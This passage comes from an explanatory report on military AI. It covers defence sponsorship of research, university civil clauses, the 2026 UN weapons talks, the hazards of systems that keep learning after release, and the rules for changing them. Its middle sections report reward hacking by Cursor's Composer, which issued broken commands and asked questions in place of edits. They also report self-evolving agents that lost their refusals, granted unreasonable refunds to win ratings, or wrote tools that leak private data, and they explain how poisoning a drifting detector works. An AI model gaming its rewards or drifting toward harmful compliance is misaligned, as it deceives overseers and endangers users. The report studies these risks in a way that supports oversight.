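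Garcia and Katirai read each sponsor's website, searched for its name together with words such as "defence", and checked the names against six databases. One researcher did most of the labelling. Their military category includes arms makers such as Lockheed Martin, but also companies for which military customers are a sideline. Sponsorship is not evidence that any paper from the conference ended up in a weapon, and they claim no such causal link. They relied mainly on English-language sources, which may partly explain why they found military ties for 38 per cent of American sponsors but 9 per cent of Chinese ones.

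The data-labelling companies stand out, with 79 per cent having military or surveillance ties, mostly through contracts with defence and police agencies. The group is small (11 out of 14 would give that figure), but the result fits Simmons-Edler and colleagues' belief that armies are short of labelled data.

Military organisations sometimes fund research with a civilian purpose. NATO's science programme funded work on finding landmines from the air, including a project in which drones film trained honeybees as they gather over traces of explosive. Landmines caused 6,279 casualties in 2024, nine in ten of them civilians. An army could use the same technique to clear a path for an attack. A university that refused all military funding could lose projects like this one, although a conference would avoid an awkward dependence by refusing all military sponsors.

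### Civil clauses

Some universities have adopted civil clauses, which commit them to research for civilian and peaceful purposes only. Germany's first dates from 1946, when the occupying powers banned military research at the Technical University of Berlin, which had helped to develop the V-2 rocket. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 70 German universities and research institutions with such clauses. The founding convention of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, also rules out work for military requirements. Japan's national science council made a similar commitment in 1950 and reaffirmed it in 2017, two years after the defence ministry began funding university projects directly.

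Recently, however, governments have encouraged closer ties between civilian and military research. In 2024 the European Commission called for more research with both civilian and military aims, and Germany's research ministry proposed funding incentives for civilian and military researchers to cooperate. Bavaria went furthest, with a law that presses its universities to work with the army and bans civil clauses.

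Altmann and colleagues defend the clauses partly by pointing to what German scientists did in two world wars. They also argue that civilian laboratories can work with colleagues from rival states and publish everything, whereas military work brings secrecy, and they fear that money for dual-use projects will come out of civilian budgets.

The case for sharing civilian advances with defence is easiest to make with an example from Ukraine. Zvook warns of incoming drones with software that began as a tool for film voices, and it would be hard to tell people under bombardment that its makers should have worked only on films. Supporters of closer cooperation also argue that rivals already draw on their own universities. China openly merges civilian and military research. Even Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who want universities to oversee military funding more strictly, don't ask them to give it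 up. They call separate, well-funded civilian and military research morally admirable but a luxury. They also concede that autonomous weapons might become necessary if an aggressor built a force that nothing else could deter.

A joint committee of Germany's main research funder and its national academy has warned that some clauses may also conflict with the constitutional freedom of research, depending on their wording and legal status.

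Both sides may overestimate how much a civil clause does. It governs which projects an institution takes on, so it can keep skilled staff and laboratories out of weapons work. But it does not bind people who read the institution's papers, so no civil clause would have prevented a radar engineer from adapting U-Net.

### The UN talks and the decision due by 2028

A treaty could regulate the finished weapon, wherever its parts came from. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has five protocols, each covering one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

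Before the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a binding protocol (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Support for some kind of rules looked strong. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). During the conference, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

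The proposal became weaker overnight. By Friday afternoon the "protocol" had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody in the room could quite explain. Early on Saturday 21 November it became an "instrument" with no settled legal status. Løvold reports that Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. States then agreed that an expert group would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028.

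The United States and Russia were the main opponents of a treaty mandate. According to the legal news service Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Earlier in the year, a US official had told the UN that human judgement in war is often flawed and that automation can make force more precise. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Duncan that critics overlook the automated guns warships already use to shoot down missiles. He also said that a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon remains responsible for what it does.

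Most of the participating governments replied that nobody had written the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. Both points have some merit. Existing law already forbids attacks on civilians, and an attack on an ordinary petrol station is hard to justify whether a pilot or a program selects the target. But the law does not clearly specify how much a person must know or approve before a machine opens fire, and a protocol could. The protocol would be difficult to enforce if, as Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue, a lawful weapon and a banned one can have identical hardware.

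The conference's Swiss president called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. Voluntary agreements are losing support. Hiebert notes that only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the declaration at the latest international summit on responsible military AI, in Spain. More than 60, including the United States, had signed the previous one. This time the United States refused, as did China, Russia and Israel.

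Over the next two years the expert group will draft provisions and recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The member states must then decide, again by consensus, so the United States or Russia could block a protocol at that stage too. Løvold concludes that governments that want binding rules will have to seek them outside the convention. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines is a precedent. Its supporters negotiated it separately after the convention had produced only partial limits, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined the treaty.

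## What changes when a machine keeps learning after release

An official who licenses a drone or a lawyer who approves a weapon examines the machine as it is at the time. If it keeps learning, it may behave quite differently a few months later, even with the same hardware and paperwork. Nobody has shown that any drone recovered in Ukraine learns in flight. But some civilian software already comes close to learning in use, so most of the evidence about what can go wrong comes from coding tools, web assistants and simulated household robots.

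### One update at a time

Online learning repeats a short cycle. The system acts, receives a signal about how well that went, adjusts its parameters and then acts a little differently. The adjustment usually follows the same rule that developers use in training before release:

*w*′ = *w* − *η*∇*E*(*w*)

*w* stands for the parameters before the update and *w*′ for the parameters after it. The error, *E*(*w*), measures how far the latest output was from the right one. The gradient, ∇*E*(*w*), contains one number for each parameter, the rate at which the error changes as that parameter increases. Because of the minus sign, each parameter moves in the direction that reduces the error, and the step size *η* (eta) controls how far it moves.

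Suppose a delivery robot has a single parameter, its estimate of how long it takes to cross a yard. It expects 40 seconds, but the crossing takes 50. If the error is half the square of the difference, the gradient is the estimate minus the actual time, or −10. With a step size of 0.1, the new estimate is 40 − 0.1 × (−10) = 41 seconds, and the robot sets off a second earlier next time. A step size of 1 would move the estimate all the way to 50, so a single crossing behind a slow forklift would erase everything the robot had learned from earlier crossings. A tiny step size would avoid that, but the robot might need weeks to adjust to a new ramp.

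In reinforcement learning, the machine gets only a score. The software estimates which parameter changes would have raised that score and adjusts the parameters in that direction. This is the same as reducing an error, if the error is defined as the negative of the score.

Most AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, do not update their parameters while in use. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), developers freeze the parameters at release and rarely, if ever, change them afterward, because each update requires training equipment and new safety tests, and may damage the model's existing abilities.

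Cursor, which makes a programming tool, is an exception. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Cursor collects billions of fragments of text from user sessions, turns the reactions into rewards, updates the model's parameters and runs a set of tests. If nothing has become much worse, it releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. Everyone receives the same update, so copies of the model do not diverge as they would if each learned separately.

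In a comparison Cursor ran on its users, the share of edits that survived in their code rose by 2.28 per cent and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. These gains modestly support the case for learning after release. *Position* (2026) makes that case for reinforcement learning in general, arguing that a system that keeps receiving rewards, but must wait for people to decide when to update it, will "leave performance on the table indefinitely".

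### Rewards that miss the point

Developers cannot put "write good code" into a formula, so they reward something they can measure. Cursor's coding model, Composer, twice learned to exploit the difference between what was measured and what the developers wanted. Composer works by issuing commands that open files or run programs. In one case, Cursor had been discarding any training example that contained an invalid command. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. The engineers fixed this by counting broken commands as failures.

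The other gap was in the part of the reward that depended on Composer's edits. A bad edit could lower the reward but a clarifying question could not, so Composer began asking questions instead of making risky edits. Its editing rate fell sharply until the engineers noticed and changed the reward. This gap was harder to see because asking a question is often the right thing to do, so nobody reading a single conversation would have spotted the problem.

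Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that a model is less likely to get away with this among real users than in a simulation, because people who want their work done will complain. That seems right for a coding tool, whose users respond within the hour and can undo a bad edit. A weapon that learned in use might be rewarded based on a camera's view of an explosion, and the people best placed to report a mistake could be dead.

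Researchers raised the general problem for weapons years ago. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), borrows a definition of machine-learning accidents that includes giving a system the wrong objective and being careless about how it learns. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists the exploitation of badly designed rewards among the reasons a rigorously tested weapon might still behave harmfully. Both papers are warnings rather than reports of an accident.

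### Systems that choose their own evidence

A learning system may also influence the data it learns from. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) examines software that uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. Police discover crime only where they patrol, and their discoveries go into the records that determine where the next patrol goes.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but by chance one has 11 recorded incidents and the other 10. Each day the software sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded incidents, and the patrol records one more. After 100 days the records show 111 incidents in one district and 10 in the other. Each new entry is accurate, but the records make crime look far higher in the first district when it is the same in both. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the same feedback loop and notes that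 designers often fail to account for how a model's predictions shape its later training data.

An army could create a similar loop by training a detector on its own attacks. If it labelled everything its drones had struck as a military object, each false alarm would become a training example. In the imaginary town described earlier, about two out of three alarms were false, so about two out of three new labels would be wrong. The detector would then learn to flag more objects like those it had wrongly flagged. UNIDIR warns that operators of complex systems may not realise that such loops exist, because they can infer them only from the results.

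### Losing old skills

The update rule reduces the error on the latest task but does not protect performance on earlier ones. A model stores all its skills in the same parameters, so a change that improves one skill can damage another. If an orchard robot learns to pick pears one autumn, it may be worse at picking apples the next year. Engineers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

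How much a model forgets depends on how it learns. *RL's Razor* (2025) measured how well models performed on older, unrelated tasks after being trained on new ones, three in language and one in robot simulation. Models that learned by copying correct examples improved on the new task but forgot a substantial amount. The loss was steepest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a sharp drop on the older ones. Models trained by reinforcement learning forgot less. The further a model's outputs moved from those of the original model, the more it forgot.

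*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for robots. The researchers took large models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements, and used reinforcement learning to train them on one task after another. The models forgot little, even without the special methods engineers had invented to prevent forgetting. They forgot more when the researchers trained them to copy examples instead. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens actions the model already sometimes takes, while copying pushes the model towards the action in the example, however unlikely it was to take that action before.

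So forgetting is not inevitable, at least for large models that learn this way. But researchers can detect forgetting only in skills they think to test. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends judging each update by the old skills it preserves as well as the new ones it adds.

### A filter that drifts

The effect of corrupted input is easiest to follow in a system with one parameter, such as a filter that screens pressure readings from a pipeline. The filter accepts any reading within 10 of its average and rejects the rest as faulty. After accepting a reading, it moves the average a tenth of the way towards that reading, using the same rule and step size as the delivery robot. Suppose the average starts at 0, which represents normal pressure, and each new reading is 9 above the current average.

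| Readings received | Average | Range accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 to 10 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 0.8 to 20.8 |
| 23 | 20.7 | 10.7 to 30.7 |
| 50 | 45 | 35 to 55 |

The filter accepts every reading, and each one moves the average by 0.9. After 12 readings it rejects a reading of 0, which was normal at the start. After 23 it rejects everything it originally accepted, although it has followed its rule correctly throughout. A frozen filter would have accepted the first two readings, 9 and 9.9, and rejected the third, 10.8, and all later ones.

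The readings might come from a failing sensor or from someone deliberately sending false ones, but they could also be genuine. If the pressure really rose by 0.9 with each reading, the average would eventually trail it by 9, and the filter would receive exactly this series. Its makers let it learn so that it could follow such changes, but the readings alone aren't enough to distinguish a real change from a false one.

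In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) studied detectors that use this rule to spot unusual network traffic. They proved that an attacker who controls all the data can move the average by the same amount with every reading, for as long as the attack lasts. A filter that gave equal weight to every reading it had accepted would be much harder to mislead, because each new reading would count for less than the one before. If it began with ten readings, the same attack would move its average by about 16 after 50 steps and would take roughly 1,550 steps to move it by 45. The filter would be just as slow to follow a real change.

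The attacker's share of the data also matters. If an attacker supplied one reading in ten, each 9 too high, and the filter kept accepting the other readings, which averaged 0, Kloft and Laskov's model implies that the average would settle near 1. A filter on a company's network may well face an attacker with such a small share. But over a battlefield, the enemy controls much of what a drone sees and already puts out decoys.

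### How long a test result lasts

Suppose the makers of a system run 3,000 independent trials before release and see no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of passing all *n* trials would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is the formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives for medical trials in which no patient suffers the harm in question. For 3,000 trials the answer is 0.0998 per cent, or about one failure in 1,000. With any higher failure rate, the trials would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. The makers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1 per cent.

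They can say so only about the version they tested, in conditions like those of the trials. Distribution shift can make the result unreliable even for a frozen model, and learning also changes the model itself. The pipeline filter fails when it refuses a normal reading, one between −10 and 10. As released, it never fails, so it would pass 3,000 trials or 3 million. After 23 corrupted updates, it refuses every normal reading. The trials were done correctly, but their results don't apply to the updated filter.

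The makers could test each new version, but if a model changes every five hours, running 3,000 trials on each version would mean completing ten a minute, day and night. That is easy enough for software on a server but very hard for a drone that has to fly each trial. A failure rate of 0.1 per cent is also far too high for some purposes. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which uses self-driving cars as its example, notes that some systems must be so reliable that no feasible amount of failure-free operation could prove they are. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure, and an update would put the result in doubt.

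Evidence collected before a machine changes still has some value afterwards. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) treats retraining, a software update or a move to a new city as reasons to doubt a self-driving car's past record. It offers a cautious statistical method for combining that record with data from new driving, so that developers need less new data. It is hard to judge how relevant the old record remains. An engineer who replaces a brake pad knows roughly what has changed in the car, but a small update to an opaque model could affect almost any of its behaviour.

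If each copy of a machine learns by itself, its makers also have to deal with many versions at once. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, points out that a soldier who has learned to fire one howitzer can fire any other of the same model. With a weapon that learns, the soldier would also need to know that particular unit's history. Scherer imagines a unit that had fought in the Caucasus, where snipers often used houses with certain features. Later, in Sana'a, it fires at a similar house and kills ten civilians. The officer in charge had given the same order to other units of that model without incident, but those units had different histories.

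### Gaak and the lesson for weapons

In June 2002 a small robot called Gaak escaped from the Magna science centre in Rotherham, England, where visitors watched robots compete and supposedly evolve. *Robot learns how to escape from exhibition* (Higgens, 2002) reports that Noel Sharkey, the professor in charge, left Gaak unattended in a makeshift paddock outside the arena and returned 15 minutes later to find that it had forced its way out. It had travelled down an access slope and through the front door to the car park entrance, where a visitor nearly drove over it.

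There is little evidence for the headline's claim that the robot learned to escape. *It's life, Jim, but not as we know it* (Herbert, 2002) had described the experiment four months earlier. "Predator" robots hunted "prey" robots and drained their batteries. From time to time, staff were to take the two robots with the most energy and copy half the "genes" of each into another robot, which would replace the weakest. These genes were settings that determined where, when and how fast a robot moved. By this description, people changed the robots' settings between generations, and Gaak was not rewriting its own in the paddock.

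The escape shows that a mobile machine left alone behind a weak fence can end up somewhere dangerous, and that its behaviour can surprise the person who built it, but not that learning was the cause. A robot that keeps moving and turns away from obstacles will probably find a gap eventually, and neither article mentions a comparison with an unevolved robot in the same paddock. There is also no sign that Gaak was trying to leave. Sharkey told reporters that the robots were harmless.

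An essay on the University of Oxford's politics blog, first published in February 2016, used Gaak as a warning about weapons. In its version, the robot crossed the car park and reached the M1 motorway, which is further than it got in the 2002 report. The essay concludes from this story that learning machines are unpredictable. It then argues that nobody could adequately test a learning weapon, because the weapon would keep changing, and that an enemy might take control of one by feeding it false sensor data. Both concerns are reasonable, but they do not depend on Gaak, and the pipeline filter illustrates them better.

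The essay also suggests that a machine able to change its sub-goals might one day change its goals, and so decide which orders to follow. Gaak's behavior doesn't support this. The update rule changes the parameters, but the measure of error stays the same unless someone rewrites it. A system can still satisfy that measure in a way its makers never wanted, as Composer did, and a weapon that did so would be dangerous even if its goals never changed. The essay acknowledges that there was no evidence of learning weapons in combat at the time.

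### Agents that rewrite their notes and tools

Since 2025, researchers have run controlled experiments on software that changes itself. Many of these experiments concern AI agents whose model parameters stay fixed. The agents can still learn by keeping notes on past tasks, saving small programs for later use or editing their own standing instructions. They resemble planning software in a data centre more than the detector on a small drone, which keeps no such notes.

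Developers have good reason to let agents learn like this. In *Learning on the Job*, an agent wrote itself short lessons after each task, based only on being told whether it was right or wrong. It succeeded 1.6 times as often as an agent that could only look things up in a fixed collection of documents. When it also saw the correct solution after a failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong without anyone intending it. In one experiment, an agent built on a large Chinese coding model worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds and summarised its strategies. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without these summaries in view. With the summaries, its refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share of harmful requests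 it fulfilled rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. It neither refused nor fulfilled the remaining quarter, so the fall in refusals somewhat exaggerates the increase in harm. Telling the agent to treat the summaries only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9 per cent.

Another of their agents handled simulated customer complaints for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as the way to earn high ratings. Ten queries are too few to measure a failure rate precisely, but the cause is fairly clear from the logs. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which reports follow-up tests, explains that such an agent stores episodes that earned good feedback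 and later retrieves those most similar to its new task, whether or not they were good examples to follow.

Models that retrained their own parameters deteriorated more gradually. Shao and colleagues examined several models that had trained on tasks they generated themselves. All of them became less safe, although the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. In the two models the researchers followed through 200 training steps, safety declined bit by bit. An agent trained to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and avoiding phishing websites. Its loss of caution resembles the orchard robot's loss of skill with apples.

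Their results on tools are weaker evidence about learning, because neither test compared an agent before and after a period of learning. In the first, agents wrote a small program for one task and reused it in a riskier one, and they behaved unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average across eight models. In the second, the researchers hid malicious code in popular public software, and the best of six models refused to adopt it only 7.28 per cent of the time. The same model refused 69 per cent of the time once the researchers told it to check whether the software was safe. The high failure rates may mostly reflect careless programming rather than learning.

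Memory might do harm simply by making the model's input longer, since long inputs can distract a model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents collect notes from harmless web tasks and then gave the agents harmful requests. For comparison, they replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the agents carried out in a web browser.

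| Model | No notes | Notes from harmless tasks | Extra text of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length accounts for little of the increase, so the content of the notes must be responsible. Simulated household robots showed the same pattern, mostly with smaller increases. Zhao and colleagues read the cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and found that the notes mainly explained how to complete tasks. An agent that has recorded only successful tasks has no example of one it should have declined. The more notes agents retrieved at once, the worse they behaved. Adding notes about refusals reduced the harm, but the agents also began refusing harmless requests.

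*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared each learning agent with an identical one that could not change itself. Both worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, finances and medical records. The learning agents first did ordinary tasks and could update their instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback. The researchers then switched learning off and gave both agents new tasks that they could complete safely. The learning agents completed 47.2 per cent of these tasks, compared with 35.7 per cent for the fixed agents. But the learning agents also failed on safety in 316 of 720 tests, while the fixed agents had no safety failures.

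The contrast between 316 and zero is misleading by itself, because the researchers had searched for tests that the unchanging agent would pass and the learning agent would fail. They openly acknowledge this and compare the search to deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A fairer comparison includes every task they tried during the search. In 3,435 attempts each, the learning agents failed 1,105 times (32 per cent) and the unchanging agents 833 times (24 per cent). Learning made failures about a third more common, but the unchanging agents also failed often. Because these tasks still came from a search for failures, neither percentage is an estimate for everyday use.

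Das and colleagues found the highest failure rate, 56 per cent of the selected tests, among agents that could change their tools. One of these agents had written a program for handling the user's records that hid private details only if an option was turned on. Any later task that used the program without that option would expose those details.

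## Rules for changing a learned system

Many of these failures came from changes that took effect before anyone checked them. Developers can usually avoid this and still let a system improve with experience. The system gathers data while in use, but developers train it separately, and people test the result before installing it. Regulators already expect something like this for medical software and aircraft, but the rules for weapons are much looser.

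### From a frozen model to a new version

Suppose a company has 500 apple-picking robots and wants them to pick pears as well. It first freezes the model, so that accident investigators won't need to know a particular robot's history.

The robots save pictures as they work. If the company kept only those that led to a successful pick, it would train the next version only on fruit that the current one had chosen, much as the police records showed crime only where officers patrolled. It should also keep a random sample of all the pictures, including those of fruit that the robots passed over, and have people label them without seeing the model's answers.

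Engineers then retrain the model on the company's own computers, where they can inspect the data and throw out anything suspicious. They mix old pictures of apples with the new pictures of pears, so that the model is less likely to lose its ability to recognize apples.

Next, they run the old and new versions on the same fixed set of, say, 2,000 pictures. The old version gets 40 wrong and the new one 36, but the new version may have corrected 18 of the old mistakes and made 14 new ones. If several of those 14 show a worker's hand beside the fruit, the company should not release it, however good the average is. The engineers also need some test pictures that they never look at, because after many rounds they will have tuned the model to the ones they know.

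A version that passes its tests goes to a few robots first. Suppose it has a fault that occurs once in 1,000 working hours. Five robots working 40 hours a week have only an 18 per cent chance of revealing it in the first week, while 50 robots have an 86 per cent chance. The smallest stage will catch only gross faults, so the company has to wait before expanding. If it had updated all 500 robots at once, the fault would have occurred about 20 times in that week.

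Throughout, each robot logs which version it is running, what its camera sees and what it does. The company keeps the old version ready to reinstall and decides beforehand under what conditions it would switch back, since people who have worked for months on an update are poorly placed to judge whether it has failed. Switching back restores the old behaviour but does not repair any damage done while the update was running.

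Developers of AI agents also have to test and log the notes and small programs that the agents write for themselves, and be able to restore earlier versions.

All this takes time, and some of the delay is useful. UNIDIR calls a system tightly coupled when there is no slack between its parts, so that trouble in one immediately affects the next. It argues that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, however carefully people design them. Online learning tightly couples a system's behaviour to its latest data. A week between collecting the data and installing the new version gives people a chance to notice problems.

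### A limit on total movement

Some systems can't wait for the next version. A pressure sensor may drift as it ages, for example, and a filter that never adjusted would soon reject good readings. The makers of such a filter can let it learn but limit how far it may move from the state they tested:

|*w* − *w*₀| ≤ *c*

Here *w* is the current value of the parameter, *w*₀ is its value when tested, and *c* is the greatest distance allowed between the two. If an update would take *w* past the limit, the software sets *w* to the limit.

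The corrupted readings moved the pipeline filter's average from 0 to 45 in 50 steps of 0.9. With a limit of 5 on the total change, the average would have reached 4.5 after five readings and 5 after the sixth, and stayed there. A limit on each step would not have helped, because no single step was large.

| Limit on the filter's average | Average after 50 readings | Range accepted | Still accepts a reading of 0? |
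|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 35 to 55 | No |
| At most 1 per reading | 45 | 35 to 55 | No |
| At most 5 from the tested value | 5 | −5 to 15 | Yes |

The limited filter still makes mistakes. It now rejects readings between −10 and −5, which were normal at the start, and accepts some readings above 10, which were abnormal then. But its makers could have worked out these worst cases before release and tested the filter at both ends of its permitted range.

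The limit also stops the filter from following a large genuine change. If the pressure really rose to 45, the filter would start rejecting true readings, and someone would have to investigate and perhaps approve a new tested value. The limit works only if these approvals are careful. A technician who raised the tested value by 5 whenever the filter rejected readings would need eight resets to let the average reach 45.

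A small update to a neural network can change its behaviour a great deal, so developers would do better to limit the change in its outputs than the size of the update. For example, they could block any update that makes the model answer more than 1 per cent of a fixed set of cases differently from the tested version. *RL's Razor* found that models forgot more as their outputs moved further from the original model's, which gives this kind of measure some support. However, the check can't detect changes in situations that the fixed cases leave out.

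### Medical software, the EU's AI Act and aircraft

Since December 2022, American law has let manufacturers of medical devices submit a plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan, along with the device. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without asking again. Previously, each significant change needed a new authorisation, which was awkward for software that could improve every few months.

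The FDA's guidance on AI software, which it completed in December 2024, divides a plan for changing the software into three parts. The manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, and test and install each update, and assesses the benefits and risks, including how several changes might affect one another.

Suppose a program looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow a version retrained on images from a new make of scanner to go to hospitals, provided that it still finds at least 92 per cent of the strokes in a locked set of test scans. The plan could not allow changes that make the program detect brain tumours instead, because changes must stay within the device's original intended use.

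The FDA's guidance also covers changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ from one hospital to another, so a medical device could in principle learn while in use. But the manufacturer would have to specify beforehand what could change and how the software would test each change, which is difficult for open-ended learning.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a similar provision for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling a system, a provider must assess whether it complies with the Act, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning after release, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it at the first assessment. Providers must also reduce the risk of feedback loops like the one in the policing example.

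None of this applies to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the Act's preamble, national security is the responsibility of the member states, and international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. Because the exclusion depends on purpose, the Act can cover an object detector in a factory but not the same detector in an attack drone. A company that sells one product for both civilian and military use still has to comply, but an army that buys it can retrain it for military use without following the Act.

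Aviation is stricter about learning itself. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 guidance covers only models that learn offline and are frozen when the agency approves them. EASA left online learning, in which a model keeps learning during use, for later. A manufacturer can still improve a frozen model, but the new version is a design change and needs approval under the ordinary rules.

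EASA has good reason to be cautious. A doctor can overrule a faulty stroke detector if there is time to look at the scan, but some failures in a large airliner would probably destroy the aircraft. Such a failure must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate this by testing alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers therefore have to argue from an analysis of the design, and they can hardly do that for a model whose parameters keep changing.

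### What a weapons review assumes

A weapons review is a state's check on whether it can lawfully use a new weapon. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires member states to carry one out when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a weapon. They must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Few states seem to do this systematically. The United States never joined the protocol but has its own long-standing review process.

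Reviewers normally work from evidence about a finished design, such as a missile's accuracy and what it does if it loses its target. Their conclusion holds only while the weapon behaves as the evidence showed. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews therefore advises states to repeat the review when they modify a weapon that has already passed.

If a weapon learns in use, reviewers have to foresee what it might meet on a battlefield, how its software would change in response and whether the resulting behaviour would be lawful. They cannot test every possible sequence of events because there are far too many. A weapon that selects its own targets is even harder to review, because reviewers must also consider the rules on telling civilians from combatants, which a commander normally applies at the time of an attack.

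Many lawyers therefore favour further reviews after the weapon enters service. But a review in June may find that the weapon has been behaving unlawfully since April. To reduce this risk, each review could cover both what the weapon does now and what it could plausibly learn before the next review. Engineers would then have to restrict its learning enough for reviewers to make that prediction, as the total limit does for the filter. The weapon could also report changes in its own behaviour, so that reviewers know when an early review is needed.

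Under one proposal, a weapon could keep getting better at a fixed task without a new review as long as the risk of unlawful harm did not rise. A gun that learned to aim further ahead of a fast vehicle would not need a new review, but a gun that learned to fire at targets closer to civilians would, even if it hit more targets. In practice, the two kinds of change may be hard to separate, because a gun that aims better can open fire from further away, where its camera is worse at distinguishing a military truck from a civilian one.

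Reviews would also face serious practical obstacles. Reviewers would need access to weapons in a war zone and, if each copy learned separately, might have to examine every one. Operators could not easily take over this work. UNIDIR points to aerospace research in which greater autonomy complicated the human's job, because people lost track of what the machine was doing and struggled to intervene in time. A soldier supervising several drones is unlikely to notice that one of them has recently become slightly less cautious.

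A state can avoid most of this by deploying only weapons that no longer learn and reviewing each significant new version. It could also borrow the change plan from medicine and have its lawyers approve a narrow range of updates in advance.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), most recently updated it in January 2023. The directive has no specific rule on systems that keep learning while in use.

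Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before they enter service. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected do not need these approvals. An operator can't meet that condition just by naming a model of tank, because under the directive that is a type of target, not a specific group. A drone sent to find and attack any tank of that model would therefore need the approvals. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming weapons are also exempt.

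A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved, enough to fall outside the original approval. Smaller changes still require tests to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features. The service that owns the weapon must also monitor it for changes that require more testing.

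These rules should catch most deliberate retraining. They work less well for online learning, because a weapon that adjusts its detector slightly after every flight may never make a single substantial change. It could leave the approved range gradually, as the filter did. The officials could prevent this by limiting total change when they first approve the weapon, but the directive does not require such a limit.

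Under the directive, developers must show that AI components are robust and can be quickly reprogrammed with new data, although it sets no pass marks. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* overstates the gap when it reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. When there is an urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior approvals, but the waiver clause does not cover the separate section on testing.

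Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, the defence secretary had 90 days to update the directive and must review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the first time the policy has had a fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions within the existing framework. The deadline passed on 3 September, but a published replacement is hard to find.

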